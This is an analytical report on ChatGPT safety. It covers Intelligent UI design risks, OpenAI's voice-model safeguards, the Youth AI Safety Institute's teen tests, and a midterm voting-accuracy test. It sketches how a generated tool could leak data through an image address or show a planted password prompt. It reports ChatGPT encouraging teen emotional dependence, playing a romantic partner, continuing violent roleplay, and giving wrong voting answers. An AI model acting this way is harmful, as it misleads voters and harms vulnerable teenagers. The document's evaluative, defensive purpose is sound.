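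Three design features could reduce these risks. For each one, the table lists what OpenAI has documented and what would have to be true for the feature to protect users.

| Protection | Documented by OpenAI | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed components | A library of ready-made parts and a compiler that draws them | The library limits what a generated tool can do |
| Isolation | No details for Intelligent UI in the release notes | A generated tool can't read other chats or contact outside servers |
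| Output classifiers | Classifiers for dangerous requests and for teenagers | They also read labels, formulas and chart values |

OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Digital Matters, describes the parts as "native, streamable components". Besides allowing an early display, a fixed library can be safer than letting the model write its own code, because the model can only use parts in the library. If the map component can only show places on a map, an attacker can't use it to read the user's other conversations.

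This restricts how each part behaves but not the words on it. If the library contains an ordinary text box, the model could still write "Enter your password" above it. To prevent that, OpenAI would need to check the labels as well.

It is also unclear how much of each tool is built from fixed parts. OpenAI's examples include a retro game, which is hard to build from charts and buttons alone. The library might have a special component for games, or the model might write some of the program itself. If the model does write some of it, the game's security would depend much more on isolation.

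Google gives its model more freedom to write code. In dynamic view, an experiment in the Gemini app based on Google Research's *Generative UI*, the model designs and codes a custom interface for each prompt. Examples include fashion advice, an introduction to fractals and a maths game for children. This approach can produce things that aren't in a prebuilt library, but it also gives a mistake or a hidden instruction more ways to affect the result. That is a reason to expect OpenAI's design to be easier to secure, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's interfaces are safer than Gemini's, because a carefully isolated program can be safer than a component with a bug.

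Isolation means running a tool in a closed area, often called a sandbox, where it can't reach the rest of the app. Liang recommends that companies control this environment and keep sessions separate, so that one user's data can't appear in another user's session. OpenAI says each task in Codex Cloud, a different product that runs programming jobs on remote computers, "gets its own isolated workspace". That statement doesn't establish that OpenAI also isolates the tools ChatGPT generates, though it would be reasonable to do so.

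A generated tool with network access can leak data without an obvious "send" button. For example, it could request a picture from an outside server and include the user's salary in the picture's address. The user would see a harmless image, or nothing at all, while the server would record the salary. Blocking all network requests from generated tools would prevent this. Tools that show maps could still work if the ChatGPT app fetched the maps itself and let the generated tool choose only the location.

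Output classifiers could catch some of what remains, such as a request for a password in a label or a dangerous target weight in a chart, but they would need to check the whole interface, including values that appear only when someone presses a button. This is harder if ChatGPT shows a chart while the model is still writing, because the harmful value may arrive last and the user may have seen most of the chart before the check is complete. Holding the chart back until then would be safer but would give up part of the earlier display that OpenAI presents as an advantage.

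### What OpenAI did for voice

OpenAI dealt with a similar problem in the voice models it introduced in July, which can listen and speak at the same time. Their output also reaches the user before the whole answer exists. According to the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), OpenAI aimed for protection on par with its text models and added "some new safeguards specifically for the new voice modality".

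The system checks what the user says and what the model generates during the conversation. If it detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message or show support resources in text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call. The equivalent for an interface would be to stop generating a chart halfway through, replace it with a message or disable a tool already on the screen.

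OpenAI also built two sets of tests for voice:

- The first used real recordings from people who had agreed to share them and, like the Production Benchmarks, concentrated on difficult cases. OpenAI transcribed the recordings, generated the new model's answers and graded them.
- The second used artificial requests written from OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI converted them to speech and played them to the model, so it could include rare situations that the recordings might not contain.

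The new models did at least as well as the old ones on all the artificial requests. On the real recordings, the larger model's score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, and the smaller model's score for sexual content fell from 0.97 to 0.95. OpenAI found neither drop statistically significant. The difference between the two sets is still informative, because OpenAI notes that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that failures in them can be subtler. If the same is true of interfaces, tests with artificial requests for calculators and forms wouldn't be enough.

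Before release, internal and external testers also tried to make the voice models misbehave in several languages, with the system-level safeguards switched off. They ran the first round before the models had any safety training, which gave OpenAI a baseline, and two more as the safeguards improved. Some of the risks they tested, such as impersonation and child-like voices, matter mainly for speech. Early results led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, while the models' handling of voice cloning already complied with its policy. Similar testing of Intelligent UI might show that some of the risks above are minor and that others need more work.

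The comparison with GPT-Live is somewhat unfair to Intelligent UI, because GPT-Live was a new family of models with its own card, while Intelligent UI is a feature of models that OpenAI had to test anyway. The labels and explanations in a generated interface are still text, so much of the models' safety training should carry over. Text training helps less with speech, which adds tone, accents and interruptions.

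OpenAI considered the cybersecurity risk from GPT-Live highly constrained because the voice models lacked broad access to tools of their own at launch and couldn't execute code. It promised to reassess the safeguards before enabling more tools. But the same reasoning may not apply to interactive tools, so OpenAI should explain whether Intelligent UI runs code that the model has written and, if so, what that code can access.

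### Turning the visuals down

Digital Matters reports that users who don't want interactive answers can switch to a simpler style on the web with ChatGPT's "Layout and visuals" setting. Subscribers with access to the Pro reasoning option can also avoid interactive answers by choosing it, though they will probably wait longer.

An Enterprise administrator can turn off access to GPT-6 Sol, but Digital Matters found no separate administrator switch for Intelligent UI as of 10 October. An employer that wants the new model's text without its forms would have to ask each employee to change their own setting. Even then, the employer couldn't control what staff do in ChatGPT on free personal accounts.

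According to its release notes, OpenAI restricts some other recent features to users aged 18 and over, including dots, which are agents that keep working between conversations, and message predictions in Codex. The entry for Intelligent UI mentions no such limit. Leaving it open to teenagers is understandable, because it can explain a bicycle or produce a quiz, and excluding them would deprive them of useful help with schoolwork. But teenagers are also among the users most likely to be harmed by a bad diet calculator, and a style setting protects only those who know about it and change it.

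## Tests of ChatGPT by outsiders

On 7 October 2026, the day OpenAI began putting GPT-6 into Chat, the Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The Institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American organisation that campaigns for online safety. Its assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, is based on more than 4,000 prompts. The Institute finished testing on 28 September, so the results cover earlier models and the product around the model, but don't directly measure the October models.

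### What ChatGPT for Teens adds to the model

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 18 August, users get this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18. It isn't a separate model. OpenAI adds instructions, classifiers, settings and reminders to the ordinary one, so most of them could stay in place when the model changed in October. The main parts are:

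- a setting that reduces sensitive content, which teenagers can't switch off
- Study mode, which guides students through homework with hints, and Study Hours, a daily period in which new chats start in that mode
- reminders to take breaks and to be careful with private pictures
- for parents who link their account to their child's, alerts about possible danger and Quiet Hours, during which the app shuts down

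OpenAI also updated its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. With teenagers, ChatGPT shouldn't use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Whether it follows these rules probably depends more on the model than on the features around it.

### Answers to teenagers in crisis

The Institute ran about half its prompts between 13 July and 17 August, before the launch, and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 prompts in its mental health test should be answered with a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical resource. Testers then sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and tallied what the answers contained.

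| Content of the answer | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The Institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, is based on the 26% of answers that gave no resource after the launch. Before the launch, the figure was 23%. The difference is about six prompts and could easily be chance. The number of answers that gave a hotline fell by about 20, which is better evidence that something changed.

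That fall varied widely by topic. The share of answers with a hotline dropped from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. A missing hotline may not matter much if the answer sends a teenager with low mood to a doctor instead. It is harder to excuse a missing hotline in answers about suicide and self-harm, where the share fell from 88% to 77%. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants products to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, because a miss can be fatal. ChatGPT fell short of that target on suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and eating disorders.

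OpenAI disputes this, saying that larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the same period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both sides could be right, because the number of hotlines displayed can rise when more teenagers use ChatGPT or when it offers help where nobody needs it. In the Institute's own test, ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in answer to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which warranted one. To rebut the finding, OpenAI would need to publish how often hotlines appear in the conversations that call for them.

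The Institute writes that some protections "got worse with the new Teen mode", but a change of model may be the cause instead. On 6 August, during the first round of tests, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in Chat with the August GPT-5.6 models. The Institute doesn't name the models it tested, but much of the first round probably ran on the old model and the second round on the new ones. It acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of a model change from that of the teen settings.

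Some of the changes look more like the effect of a new model. Answers became about half as long, and OpenAI had tuned the August models for brevity. Before the launch, nearly every answer to the 201 prompts contained a question, often a check on whether the user was in immediate danger, but only 13% did afterwards. The answers also became harder to read, going from about an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level on matched prompts.

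OpenAI's own August results were similar. The August models did worse than GPT-5.5 Instant in OpenAI's long simulated conversations about self-harm. On eating disorders, OpenAI's score for teenagers improved, and the Institute likewise found that more answers gave some kind of resource (83%, up from 78%). If the August change of model explains much of this, the October change could have changed the results again, for better or worse. The most direct way to find out would be to send the same 201 prompts to the October models.

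### Which other protections held

ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay in both rounds, and it generally didn't give teenagers methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. The Institute's clinical reviewers thought much of what it told teenagers in crisis was sound, and in some areas better than before the launch.

ChatGPT was less consistent when a request was indirect. The romance filter caught "I want to kiss you", but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", ChatGPT played the role of the tester's partner. It also continued a scene about a shooting after saying it would keep the scene non-graphic, although OpenAI's rules for teenagers ban first-person violent roleplay even when it isn't graphic.

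Outside tests conflict most clearly with OpenAI's scores on emotional dependence. The August models did well on OpenAI's test of emotional reliance for teenagers, but the Institute found friend-like language throughout its test conversations with ChatGPT, and this changed little after the launch. When a tester wrote that their friends were worried about how much they talked to ChatGPT, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

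The disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure. The Institute objects even when ChatGPT names deep blue as its favourite colour, because that implies it has preferences. This seems strict for a harmless question, though it is close to what OpenAI's published rules require. The reply about the worried friends is a problem by either standard. The October models scored much lower than the August ones on OpenAI's test, so there is little reason to think GPT-6 fixed the problem.

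Several of the features around the model were easy to get past:

- **Study Hours:** a teenager could delete the "@study" label from a message, after which ChatGPT completed every assignment. OpenAI told Fried that it had made leaving Study mode possible on purpose.
- **Quiet Hours:** changing the device's time zone reopened the app.
- **Break reminders:** testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts.
- **Age prediction:** testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, some of them stating outright that the user was 13. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version.

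OpenAI says that age prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some extra protection in the meantime, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. A seven-day test therefore can't show that the system never works. But two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old to go without the full safeguards, including the classifier that OpenAI cites in defence of its lower October scores.

Press summaries of these findings differed. NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reported that most of the safeguards failed, while ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) was more cautious. Saying that most failed is reasonable for the features listed above and the parental alerts, but not for ChatGPT's refusals of the most dangerous requests.

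### The missing parental alerts

In its most worrying test, the Institute checked the alerts by creating more than a dozen new free accounts and linking each to a parent's account. Testers then posed as teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, and made this explicit in the first few messages. The conversations lasted from less than five minutes to an hour. None produced an alert, although OpenAI aims to send one within an hour.

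OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which takes about three hours. It added this waiting time to a help article only after reviewing a draft of the assessment. The Institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Writing for the Institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) adds that some failures came "well beyond that window".

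The strength of the finding depends on how many accounts were past the three hours, which the Institute doesn't report. One or two missed alerts could be bad luck, but if there were ten, OpenAI's explanation would explain very little.

The Institute thinks alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is, because its wider tests did produce four alerts, all on accounts that testers had used for weeks. But those accounts had presumably also been linked for weeks, so the alerts fit OpenAI's explanation too. Two of the alerts came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on the subject.

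A better test would be to link new accounts, wait a day and then hold the same conversations. This would help show whether alerts are delayed after linking or depend on earlier conversations about a crisis. A delay would affect each family only once, but if alerts depend on earlier conversations, they might not be sent for any teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months and then confides in it for the first time.

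Nothing about the October release suggests that a new model would repair the alerts, since they belong to the system around it.

### OpenAI's measures of 30 October

Three weeks after the assessment, OpenAI announced new safeguards against violence. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if a question looks harmless. Users of all ages will get less detail about past mass attacks. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

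Apart from age prediction, these measures do little to address the Institute's main complaints about crisis referrals, self-harm alerts and emotional attachment. OpenAI said age prediction now keeps checking new signals and can move users to the teen version later.

The weapons rule may also leave sensible questions unanswered, such as one about a rifle from a 16-year-old who hunts with a parent. OpenAI has accepted more refusals here, three weeks after it presented fewer refusals as an improvement in the October models. The rule may well be justified, but a lower rate of violent answers to teenagers from November onwards could be due to the new rule as much as to a safer model.

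OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, with updates every six months. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing particular figures, such as the error rate of age prediction. OpenAI gave the number of referrals without an earlier quarter for comparison. The first report will cover July to December 2026, which includes both the August and the October models. Monthly figures could show whether anything changed after 7 October, unlike a single six-month total.

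### Answers about voting

The other large outside test measured accuracy. Before the American midterm elections in November, the consultancy Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). In October, 13.9% of all answers about voting logistics, such as registration deadlines, were wrong or outdated. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day.

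ChatGPT got about one answer in ten wrong, compared with one in three for Anthropic's Claude and one in four for Microsoft's Copilot. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four (three Google products and Perplexity) must have gotten an average of roughly 7% wrong. ChatGPT was therefore better than average but probably worse than most of its competitors.

It is unclear which model gave ChatGPT's answers. The testers collected them in October, when OpenAI was replacing the August models, so the sample may include both generations. They may also have used something other than Chat. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, though the non-profit said it got similar results on the web. If the testers also used OpenAI's developer interface, ChatGPT's answers could have come from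 a different model.

The result neither supports nor contradicts OpenAI's reported claim that the October models make fewer factual errors. An error rate of 10% could be a large improvement or none at all, depending on the September rate. If the testers recorded the date and plan for each answer, they could compare ChatGPT before and after 7 October. That would test OpenAI's claim better than another ranking of chatbots, because anyone can look up the correct voting deadlines. OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

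### Reviews and users' complaints

Early press coverage of GPT-6 in Chat mostly described Intelligent UI without testing it. Individual complaints about cluttered layouts, faulty calculators or needless refusals can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. If a billion people each received one interactive answer a week and one in a million was broken, users could still post a thousand broken answers online every week. A complaint is more useful if it includes the exact prompt, because others can then check whether the fault recurs. A calculator that repeatedly gives the wrong result for the same inputs is good evidence that OpenAI's checks missed something, even if only one user noticed it.

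Complaints about refusals are harder to interpret because the model may not be the cause. An adult would get stricter answers from the same GPT-6 model if OpenAI's system mistook them for a teenager, and since 30 October OpenAI has been tightening the rules on some violent subjects for everyone. Before attributing a refusal to the model, a reviewer would need to check the account's age status and repeat the request on a second account.
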